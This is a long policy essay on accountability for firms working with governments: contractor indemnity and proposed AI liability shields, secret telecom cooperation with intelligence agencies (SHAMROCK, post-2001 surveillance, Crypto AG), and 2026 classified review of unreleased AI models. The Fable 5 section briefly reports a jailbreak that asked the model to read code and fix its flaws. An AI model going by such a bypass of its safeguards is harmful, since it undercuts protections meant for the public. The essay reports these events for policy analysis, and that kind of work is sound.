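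The study's explanation is that a private utility can often pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise taxes or rates. A fine on a public body also takes money from the public the regulator is supposed to protect, and a regulator can hardly close the only water supplier in town. The study doesn't exactly describe Rocky Flats, which had a private operator, but the government owned the plant and paid its bills, so a regulator had many of the same reasons to hold back.

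### Worker deaths at politically connected firms

A private firm can also have connections in government. Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, studied 276 publicly traded Chinese companies in dangerous industries such as mining, chemicals and construction from 2008 to 2013. They counted a firm as connected if one of its top executives had been a mayor or vice-mayor in the firm's home city, or had held a provincial or national post of at least that rank. They found 1,332 worker deaths in company reports, official databases and newspapers.

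Politically connected firms had 0.084 deaths a year for every 1,000 employees, compared with 0.024 at other firms. Some of the gap reflected other differences between the firms, but after adjusting for size, profitability, state ownership, industry and province, Fisman and Wang still found a death rate about three times as high at connected firms. They also compared the same companies before and after a connected executive arrived or left, and found that the rate was more than twice as high while the connection lasted. Connections were not assigned at random, so a firm already planning to cut corners might have hired a former official for protection.

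The inspection records suggest that connections may have protected firms by helping them avoid attention before an accident, but not after one. Among firms that gained or lost a connection during the study, the rate of publicly reported major safety violations in years without a worker death was zero for connected firms and 4.6% for unconnected ones. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11), partly because such reports were rare. In years when workers died, both rates were about 16%. If connections did work this way, a missing inspection would be an earlier warning of favoritism than a light punishment.

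Some Chinese provinces passed rules that denied promotion to local officials who missed their safety targets. Deaths then fell, mainly at connected firms, which suggests that a regulator's own incentives matter. But pollution fines at those firms also fell, and Fisman and Wang suspected that the firms had begun using their influence to avoid environmental rules instead.

### The case for indemnity

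Without an indemnity, no private company would do some necessary work. In 1957, the worst estimated damage from a reactor accident was more than 100 times what private insurers would cover, and a company could not sensibly risk its existence for one contract. In 1976, insurers refused to cover the makers of a swine flu vaccine, and the program went ahead only after Congress agreed that people who claimed injury would sue the government instead. A government can do such work with its own staff, but it then loses whatever skill the private company had.

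An indemnity can also help victims, because a bankrupt company cannot pay them. Its effect on how careful a firm is depends on how large the accident is compared with the firm's worth. The following example shows how much of the harm a hypothetical firm worth $10 billion would pay for.

| Harm | No protection | Full indemnity | Government pays only above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 100% | 0% | 100% |
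| $20 billion | 50% | 0% | 5% |
| $200 billion | 5% | 0% | 0.5% |

A full indemnity only slightly weakens a firm's incentive to prevent a $200 billion catastrophe, since the firm would have gone bankrupt after paying 5% of the losses. It weakens the incentive most for smaller accidents that the firm could have paid for. An indemnity that covers only losses above $1 billion preserves the firm's incentive to prevent these smaller accidents, and the precautions that prevent a moderate accident will often prevent a catastrophe as well.

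The largest AI developers are worth far more than $10 billion and could pay for many accidents that would have ruined a reactor builder in 1957. They therefore have a weaker case for protection, and a full indemnity would remove more of their reason to be careful. The case is stronger for a small AI company, or for a government project so risky that even a large lab would turn it down.

### Protections an AI lab could already use

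Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the president authorize departments to make unusual contract promises that help national defense. The Pentagon can use it to indemnify a contractor for uninsured losses from risks that the Pentagon defines as unusually hazardous or nuclear. It has done so for missile propellants and anthrax vaccine. The protection does not apply if the contractor's senior managers caused the loss through willful misconduct or bad faith.

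The Pentagon could probably give an AI lab such a promise for military work. The promise might, for example, cover an accident caused by a model during a cyber operation. It would not normally cover the lab's public release of a model, because it applies only to risks that arise from the contract. It could be hard to decide whether the promise applied if a thief stole a model's weights from a military system and used them to attack civilians.

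The government contractor defense is an immunity that courts created. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine pilot who drowned in his helicopter sued the manufacturer over an escape hatch that opened outward, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government about dangers that only the contractor knew of.

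A lab that invoked the government contractor defense would struggle to show that its model met precise specifications. The Pentagon mostly buys models that labs have already designed, and nobody can specify in advance how a large model will answer every request. The defense would be stronger if officials dictated a particular feature, such as the removal of certain refusals, so a lab could gain legal protection by giving up control over the design.

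The duty to warn has a similar weakness: it gives a contractor a good reason to report danger to the government, but no reason to withhold the product or tell anyone else. Another lab could give the Pentagon the same warning Anthropic gave about autonomous weapons, accept the "any lawful use" term, and later cite the warning in its defense.

Congress can also override the defense. In the Hanford case, the appeals court refused to let the operators use it because Price-Anderson already had its own rules on who was liable. A federal law on AI accidents might do the same, depending on how Congress wrote it.

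### Proposals for a new liability shield

Illinois legislators considered a broader protection in 2026. Senate Bill 3444 would have freed a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" it had not caused intentionally or recklessly, if it met the bill's other conditions, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). The General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* defined these harms as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. A developer that was careless but not reckless could therefore have avoided paying for a disaster. Unlike Price-Anderson, a simple exemption provides no money for the victims.

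OpenAI backed the bill. Anthropic supported a different one, which would have required public safety plans and incident reports and made developers liable for some harms to children. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the shield was unlikely to pass. In July, Illinois enacted another law instead, modeled on those in California and New York (Dougherty, *Illinois Governor Signs AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026). It requires annual independent audits of developers' safety practices (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026).

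The Trump administration opposed a federal liability shield. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that labs were asking for a liability exemption, and that the best guarantee of safety was to hold them liable for what they built. Bracken (2026) noted in *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* that Amodei's plan for slowing AI development had asked only for a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations". Such a waiver would presumably let competitors discuss safety without breaking antitrust law, but would not excuse anyone from paying damages. Bessent's criticism fits OpenAI's position in Illinois better than Amodei's plan.

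A week later, Bessent said that the Hugging Face break-in was the responsibility of OpenAI's management and that the government would not take over that responsibility (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). This is a clear policy against a general exemption, but the Pentagon could still grant an indemnity in a particular military contract without a new law.

Some members of Congress wanted to make it easier to sue AI developers. In October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would help third parties do so, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

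No general liability shield for frontier developers appears to have become law by early December 2026, but a bill with a different purpose could give labs some protection. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. If the final text also displaced ordinary injury claims under state law and gave victims no federal right to sue, the duty of care would protect people only as far as the government chose to enforce it.

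## Secret cooperation between communications firms and intelligence agencies

People living near Rocky Flats could sue once they learned that there was plutonium in their soil. If a communications company secretly passes its customers' messages to an intelligence agency, the customers may never learn that they have grounds to sue. Secrecy also hides the arrangement from people inside the company who would normally question it, such as its lawyers, directors and engineers. Official inquiries and leaks make it possible to work out who did and did not know about several of these arrangements.

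### AT&T's antitrust settlement

A company that does important work for one part of the government can gain an ally against another. In January 1949, the Justice Department sued AT&T and its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, for monopolizing telephone equipment. The department asked the court to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three companies.

AT&T was also a major defense contractor. It built missiles, managed the Sandia laboratory and would soon win a large contract for SAGE, an air defense project. According to History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit*, whose title misnames the defendant, AT&T persuaded the Defense Department that a breakup would interfere with this work. Defense officials then lobbied Stanley Barnes, head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, to dismiss the case.

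The two sides settled in January 1956, and AT&T kept Western Electric. In return, AT&T agreed to license its patents and limit its business to regulated communications, although Western Electric could still make equipment for the government. The trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting reported that AT&T, a $14 billion company, also had to sell Westrex, a film-sound subsidiary with annual sales of $16 million.

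It is hard to say how much the Defense Department's lobbying mattered. The Eisenhower administration was friendlier to business than Truman's had been, and Barnes wanted to clear a backlog of 144 antitrust cases. His staff had told AT&T in private meetings that they might drop their demand for a breakup, apparently before the lobbying began in earnest.

Because the case settled, nobody had to prove that a breakup would harm national defense. *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc.* (1981), from the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, confirms that the court heard no testimony in the 1949 case and decided no question of fact or law. But the terms were public, so people outside the negotiations could object to them. According to the Federal Judicial Center, critics attacked the settlement as too lenient, and House hearings damaged the Antitrust Division's reputation.

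### Operation SHAMROCK

During the Second World War, military censors could read every international telegram that entered or left the United States. In August 1945, the Army was about to lose this access, so it sent two men to New York to ask the telegraph companies to keep supplying foreign governments' messages. The Communications Act of 1934 generally prohibited the companies from revealing customers' messages. The Church Committee, a Senate committee that investigated the intelligence agencies in the 1970s, reconstructed what followed in *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*.

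An official at ITT "very definitely and finally refused." The Army's representatives then persuaded a vice president of Western Union, returned to ITT and suggested that the company would not want to be the only one not cooperating. ITT's president gave in that day, provided that the attorney general did not consider the program illegal. RCA's president was also willing, but wanted to hear from the attorney general first.

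The companies' lawyers all advised against taking part. The executives were willing to ignore them if the attorney general would protect the executives from the consequences. The executives also feared the communications workers' union, which regularly reported even minor violations of federal rules. The union might have stopped the program, so the executives had a reason to hide it from their workers.

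The Church Committee found no record that Attorney General Tom Clark gave the companies this protection in 1945, but all three were taking part by October. The following March, an Army officer wrote that only two or three people at Western Union and RCA knew about the program, and that nobody had established that it was legal.

The companies asked for protection again in 1947. Defense Secretary James Forrestal assured ITT and RCA that they would not face prosecution, but warned that he could not bind his successors. In June 1948, his office tried to have the law changed. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved an amendment in a closed session, but the vote was not unanimous, and defense officials did not want the full Senate to debate it. Forrestal's successor repeated the assurance in 1949, and there is no evidence that the companies asked for another. The 1949 assurance covered them only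 while Truman was president, but they kept cooperating for another 22 years after he left office in January 1953.

The government's use of the telegrams also changed. At first, its staff sorted paper tapes by hand to find foreign messages. In the 1960s, RCA and ITT began storing telegrams on magnetic tape, which the NSA could copy and search by computer. This let the agency pick out telegrams from Americans on its watch lists, which came to include antiwar and civil rights activists. By the program's last years, NSA analysts were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month. The companies still believed that the agency wanted only foreign traffic, but they never asked and the NSA never told them. Twenty years after agreeing to the original program in 1945, their executives were helping with a very different one without having made a new decision.

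The few managers who handled the arrangement day to day assumed that somebody had approved it. Some employees in Washington thought they were helping the FBI. At Western Union International, an executive remembered finding the NSA's microfilm machine in the transmission room in about 1965. He recalled that when he asked the agency to put its request in writing, it removed the machine instead. According to the NSA's records, however, another vice president found the machine in 1968, and the agency's courier could not explain its purpose. In 1972, company officials discovered that the NSA was still copying some messages and stopped the copying.

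Inside the NSA, only the director, the deputy director and one manager were responsible for SHAMROCK. Louis Tordella, who oversaw it as deputy director from 1958 to 1974, did not think any president after Truman had known about it. Senate staff investigating the CIA discovered the program by accident when they found references to it in a document search, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Time of Investigations Part 1*. The defense secretary ended the program in May 1975.

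The government still tried to keep the program secret. Attorney General Edward Levi appeared at a House hearing that October to ask for a delay, and representatives of RCA and ITT refused to testify without a subpoena. Senator Frank Church read his committee's findings into the public record on 6 November. According to that statement, the companies had decided at the outset not to keep any documents (Church Committee, 1975), so even an executive who wanted to review the program would have had no records to consult.

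### Telephone and internet surveillance after 2001

The SHAMROCK revelations helped lead to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which Congress passed to bring domestic surveillance under some oversight, as Democracy Now! recounted. The act created a secret court to approve wiretaps in intelligence cases. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to collect some international calls and emails, along with records of who had contacted whom, without going to that court. The NSA needed communications companies' help to collect this information.

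Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T in San Francisco, worked out that equipment in the building split the light signals in fiber-optic cables and sent a copy of the internet traffic to a locked room, which ordinary technicians could not enter. Klein kept some of the wiring documents when he retired in 2004. He gave them to EFF, the digital rights group, in January 2006, a few weeks after The New York Times revealed the surveillance program. The documents showed that AT&T was copying the traffic, but not what the NSA did with it.

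That May, USA Today reported that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had also given the NSA their customers' calling records. Verizon and BellSouth disputed the report, and the newspaper later said it could not confirm that those two companies had taken part.

Qwest was the known exception. Its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, said through his lawyer that the government asked for customers' records in the fall of 2001 and that he refused after learning it had no warrant or other legal authority. Nacchio also claimed that Qwest lost NSA contracts after turning down an earlier request in February 2001. He made this claim while fighting insider trading charges, and it helped his defense because expecting the contracts would have explained his optimism about the company when he sold his shares. A jury convicted him in 2007, and no court established whether the NSA had punished Qwest. USA Today's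 sources also described the refusal, so it is better supported than the claim of retaliation.

The companies that did help received regular letters from the government. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2007 that every letter said the president had authorized the program, and all but one said the attorney general had found it lawful. The exception, which covered less than 60 days, said the president's counsel had found it lawful. The Justice Department had refused to approve the program in March 2004, and the surveillance had continued for a time without its approval. A company that relied on these letters could not see the legal reasoning behind them or know how divided the government's lawyers were. The department's inspector general later criticized the department for relying on a single lawyer, John Yoo, for the original legal opinions.

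EFF sued AT&T in January 2006, and dozens of other lawsuits followed. In July 2006, Judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss EFF's case. He wrote that no reasonable company could have believed the alleged surveillance was legal, although at that stage he had to assume the allegations were true.

In July 2008, Congress required courts to dismiss these lawsuits if the attorney general certified that the government had told the company in writing that the president had authorized the program and that officials had determined it was lawful. The courts did not have to decide whether that determination was right. Walker dismissed the cases in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011, so no court ruled on whether the companies had broken the law.

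Supporters of the immunity argued that the companies had acted in good faith during an emergency and could not defend themselves in court without revealing secrets. They also warned that companies would be less willing to help in the next emergency. These are serious arguments, but the law already protected a company that had a court order or a proper certificate from the attorney general. The new immunity mattered most if the letters fell short of that standard. It also gave companies a reason to expect that Congress would protect them if they accepted a weak assurance again.

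### Crypto AG

The telegraph and telephone companies helped intelligence agencies, but the agencies eventually owned the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG. Its founder, Boris Hagelin, met the American codebreaker William Friedman in 1951 and reached what the National Security Archive (2020) calls a "gentlemen's understanding" with US intelligence to sell his best machines only to countries the United States approved. In 1967, Crypto released an electronic model whose inner workings the NSA had designed.

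The CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company in 1970 for about $5.75 million. A Liechtenstein law firm hid their ownership, and only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's involvement. Miller (2020) revealed the arrangement in the Washington Post article *The intelligence coup of the century*, using an internal CIA history and a German one. The Daily Herald also published the article, as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*.

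Crypto made secure machines for friendly governments and weakened ones for everyone else. The agencies wanted flaws that the usual statistical tests would not detect and that the company could pass off as mistakes. Managers led employees to believe that the designs came from Siemens, which advised the company. But engineers kept finding weaknesses and could not understand why managers stopped them from fixing the flaws.

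One of these engineers, Peter Frutiger, repaired the machines that Crypto had sold to Syria. In 1977, the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian diplomatic messages, and Crypto's chief executive, Heinz Wagner, fired Frutiger. The CIA was furious because it thought Wagner should have kept him on the payroll to keep him quiet.

Wagner hired another gifted engineer, Mengia Caflisch, the next year. NSA officials worried that she was "too bright to remain unwitting." She and a colleague, Jürg Spörndli, found that they could break one machine's code by comparing just 100 characters of encrypted text with the original. She later designed an algorithm that the NSA feared it could not break. Fifty machines with her design left the production line before executives noticed. The executives sold those machines to banks and put the weak algorithm back into the rest.

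Wagner eventually told some of the researchers that Crypto was "not entirely free to do what it wanted." They took this to mean that the German government had imposed restrictions, and they asked fewer questions. The agencies also recruited a respected Swedish mathematician, Kjell-Ove Widman, as Crypto's scientific adviser. He met the NSA every six weeks and brought back designs that few of the company's engineers felt able to challenge. His job was to protect the kind of flaws that a senior technical reviewer would ordinarily help a company find.

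### The Swiss investigations

Swiss authorities had several chances to uncover the operation. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the parliamentary committee that oversees Swiss intelligence, describes a 1977 complaint to the federal police in which Crypto's former head of research and development said that American and German intelligence owned the company and had it weaken machines for export. He was probably Frutiger, given the date and the details. The army's signals office didn't obtain a suitable machine until 1982. A year later, it concluded that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering.

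In 1992, Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto salesman who did not know he was selling rigged machines. It held him for nine months, until Crypto paid $1 million that the BND had secretly provided. Crypto dismissed him soon after his return, and he took his suspicions to the press. In 1994, Swiss police questioned Bühler and 20 other people connected to the company. Only two described tampering, and the police ended their inquiry in 1995 without learning who owned Crypto.

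Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since the fall of 1993 that foreign intelligence agencies owned Crypto and that some of its machines had weak encryption. The service wanted to use the same flaws to read other countries' messages. When the police asked, it told them that it had no sign of foreign intelligence agencies behind the company. Only the service's chief and one or two others knew the truth, and they did not tell the defense minister.

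With American consent, the Swiss service later obtained technical details of the flaws. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation concluded in 2020 that Swiss law allowed the service to use a Swiss company jointly with a foreign agency to spy on other countries. But because the two sides were cooperating, Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what Crypto did. The committee held that the service should have informed its ministers and had no right to put its own intelligence interests above a criminal investigation.

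The service also managed the secret badly internally. In 2017, its director refused to accept a written note about Crypto from staff. Swissinfo reported that government ministers did not learn about the affair until the fall of 2019, a few months before journalists revealed it. By then the CIA, which had bought out the Germans in 1993, had already sold Crypto's assets.

### The case for secrecy

The agencies had a good reason to hide the Crypto operation, since no government would have bought the machines if it had known who owned the company. By the 1980s, the machines accounted for roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. During the Iran hostage crisis, President Carter often asked how Iran was reacting to American proposals. Bobby Ray Inman, then the NSA's director, said the agency could answer about 85% of the time. Inman told Miller he had no qualms about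 the operation.

Even a hint could put this source at risk. In 1986, President Reagan announced that the United States had precise evidence linking Libya to a bombing in Berlin. Iran knew that Libya also used Crypto machines, and became more suspicious of its own. Iranian officials questioned Bühler that year, six years before they arrested him. Because the operation was protected by secrecy, employees went into danger without knowing why they were at risk.

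The evidence that Crypto was valuable comes largely from people who ran the operation, but the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation also found specific cases in which Swiss authorities and the army benefited greatly from being able to decode foreign messages. The evidence that the other programs were valuable is weaker. By the time SHAMROCK ended, the NSA itself said the program was no longer a valuable source of foreign intelligence. Five inspectors general who reviewed the post-2001 program reported in 2009 that many officials had trouble naming specific cases in which it had contributed to counterterrorism successes.

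These benefits justify hiding an operation from its targets, but they do not explain why the NSA hid the use of Americans' telegrams from the companies that supplied them, or why Swiss intelligence misled the police. An outside judge or a minister with the right clearance could have reviewed either program without revealing it to a foreign government.

### How the usual checks disappeared

| | SHAMROCK | Surveillance after 2001 | Crypto AG |
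|---|---|---|---|
| Who inside the firm knew | A few executives, then the managers who ran it | Some executives, lawyers and technicians | The chief executive, one director at first, and a few others |
| Who could have objected | Company lawyers, the union and customers | Company lawyers, other technicians and customers | Engineers, sales staff, other directors and customers |
| How it became public | A Senate inquiry after 30 years | Press leaks after about four years, then Klein's documents | Leaked histories 50 years after the sale |

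In both American programs, officials' assurances replaced independent legal review. A company lawyer assesses whether a request is legal, while a promise from the attorney general mainly indicates whether executives are likely to be prosecuted. In 1945, the telegraph companies' lawyers advised that taking part would be illegal, and the executives then sought stronger assurances that they would not be prosecuted. The 2008 immunity wrote this substitution into law by letting a company escape a lawsuit if it showed that it had received a letter with the required assurances.

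The programs were also hard to end because few people knew about them. When those people retired, their successors took over the routine without knowing the reasons for it, as happened at Western Union International. Nobody had to renew the decision to cooperate, so it could outlast both the emergency and the promises that had made it possible. RSA likewise kept its suspect random number generator long after researchers published doubts about it.

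These cases are not a fair sample, because a secret arrangement that had a proper legal review and ended on time would probably never come to light. Qwest also shows that a company can refuse a request even when only a few people there know about it. But when so few people know, the outcome depends heavily on which executive receives the request.

The NSA already uses at least one frontier developer's model, and an intelligence agency could ask a lab to change a model secretly. This would be more like Crypto than SHAMROCK, because the lab's engineers would be working on the altered product and might notice problems. Anthropic has committed to show unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees. If the change appeared in those reports, this would make it harder to keep secret, since far more people would know about it than knew at the telegraph companies.

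But engineers at Crypto who knew about the flaws could not put a stop to them. Managers undid one engineer's repair and fired another for making one, and the police never got the evidence they needed. An engineer in that position needs someone to go to who can see the secret evidence and has no stake in continuing the operation.

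## Classified government review of unreleased AI models

President Trump's order for a government review of unreleased AI models is public, whereas the telegraph companies' cooperation with the NSA stayed secret for 30 years. But the tests and their results are secret, so outsiders have little idea how well the review works.

### The executive order of 2 June

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) 60 days to set up the review. They had to develop classified tests of a model's hacking ability and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross it after consulting CISA and White House officials. The government shares its assessments with developers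 "as appropriate".

Under the executive order, a developer can voluntarily ask whether a model it is building is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. It can also choose to help officials select "trusted partners", outside organizations that get the model early, partly to strengthen critical infrastructure security. The 30 days come before release to these partners, so the public may wait longer than news reports often suggest when they describe the 30 days as coming before public release. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

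This review falls between a lab's own safety tests and the launch. A full 30-day review would take longer than the 27 days between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and its release. Officials later encouraged companies to submit models as close to their final form as possible. That makes the government's tests more relevant but leaves the lab little time to retrain a model if the tests reveal a problem.

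The order also states that it does not authorize any mandatory license, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* concludes that developers keep control of their release dates, although the voluntary terms might later appear in government contracts. However, the disclaimer applies only to the order's section on frontier models, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic ten days later.

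### The August framework

The White House finished the framework for the voluntary review by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Policymakers had expected to see it because the order had classified the benchmarks and the threshold but not the framework. An official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) replied that the administration did not have to "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified.

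Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes parts of the framework, citing people briefed on it. The framework applies to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments with limited employee access and detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several agencies take part, and no single office is in charge.

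Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and that the companies that attended a White House meeting on 4 August agreed to the arrangement. Smaller labs could not find out the thresholds or who the trusted partners would be. Semafor pointed out that a company left out of the briefings might have to decide whether to join a review without seeing its rules. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objecting to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The secrecy also favors the largest developers, which helped shape rules that their smaller competitors cannot read.

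### CAISI stops publishing its evaluations

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, had been the main official source of public information about what AI models could do. It had completed more than 40 evaluations but had not published them all. Its published work included reports in September 2025 and May 2026 on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

On 9 June, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the executive order. According to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

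Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter dated 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He called the NSA's expertise critical but wanted CAISI to work alongside the agency and publish findings where possible. He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the DeepSeek reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

Budd's examples are the easiest to defend, because a report on a Chinese model that anyone can already download reveals little about American systems. A thief could use a detailed report on an unreleased American model to judge whether the model was worth stealing. The reported pause covered both kinds of report.

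### The restriction on Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, which the company offered only to selected users, but with extra safeguards against hacking. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff tried to break these safeguards. They spent thousands of hours on it, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The US government later directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5, even though it had helped test the safeguards before release.

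Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else (Fortune, 2026). GeekWire noted that Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a strong financial reason to want the model to succeed. At least one other technology executive also raised concerns, according to Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026). Officials were reportedly also worried about unauthorized access from China (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026).

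On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The letter did not explain the danger in any detail. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases. It did not object to the government having the power to block an unsafe model, but wanted a process set by law and based on technical facts.

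The Commerce Department had used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs an export license for a particular item. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the law allowed this. The regulation cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, but the ban covered nearly every foreigner. Export rules also restrict the release of technology, but a person who queries Fable 5 receives an answer, not the model's weights or code. The department could reply that a rival can train its own model on a huge number of such answers, but it has previously held that potential access alone is not a release of technology. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument.

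In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and did not need to. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler insisted the decision rested on the government's assessment of the risk, not on a phone call. Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. Outsiders could not check the assessment because CAISI had been told to stop publishing.

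The restriction ended in stages. In late June, officials let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The public learned the government's verdict from Anthropic, which said that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong", according to the Free Press Journal.

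Government pressure produced a stronger safeguard in less than three weeks, although Anthropic considered the problem minor. Anthropic also promised to give federal reviewers early access to its future frontier models and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Bove also notes that Anthropic, recently valued at $965 billion, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the risk of another shutdown could interfere with the sale.

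Kessler told the committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process in the June order. In the refusal model above, this makes retaliation both more likely and more damaging, even for a lab that sells nothing to the government. A company can legally decline the voluntary review, but it would take a large risk with its most valuable product. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW. OpenAI released the model more widely on 9 July after working closely with the government.

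### The pause in cryptography research

Encryption depends on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard to solve in a useful amount of time. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered flaws in some of the mathematics behind internet encryption. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also said there was no immediate threat to the public and the weaknesses did not affect new encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

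Even the official warnings left the urgency unclear. On 2 December, three federal agencies reported no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice the same day, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both statements could be true if the danger is serious but some way off. A bank deciding how quickly to replace its encryption would need to know which systems are affected, but the companies did not name any.

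On 6 December, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering much wider restrictions. People in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the NSA might require to see any significant code-breaking discovery first, according to the Reuters story carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

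The same day, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026, Axios) compared the reviews to a secret regulatory regime and reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". The article does not name the models, describe their faults or identify a source for the claim. These models might include Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, whose restrictions were already public. If officials also turned down models unknown to the public, the voluntary review has worked more like a licensing system than the June order suggests.

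Accounts of the pause in cryptography research also differ. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarized a New York Times account, and *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (The Straits Times, 2026) included the NSA's response to the coverage.

| Account | What it reports about a pause |
|---|---|
| The Information, 30 November, cited by Geo News | OpenAI had recently paused work on potential breakthroughs |
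| The New York Times, 3 December, cited by Faisal | The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause, and to leave further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | No pause announced; access to the findings restricted |
| VandeHei, 6 December | The administration asked the labs to pause, but it is unclear whether all of them did |
| Reuters, 6 December, carried by Geo News | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused at the NSA's request; Google's work nearly stopped in November, and one source said Anthropic's had been on hold since October |
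| The NSA, 8 December, quoted by The Straits Times | The agency is "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" |

The NSA probably asked for a pause, and at least some of the work probably stopped. Several news organizations reported it, and the agency's general denial does not rule out a request limited to cryptography. Altman did not confirm a pause, but said on a podcast that the government was right to make decisions about code-breaking research.

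A pause could also interfere with safety testing. Anthropic and OpenAI said they test models' cryptographic abilities before release. To find out whether a model can break a cipher, researchers have to let it try. If a lab stopped all such work, it might release a model without knowing whether a customer could use it to break encryption. None of the reports makes clear whether the pause covered these tests.

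### The NSA and academic cryptographers

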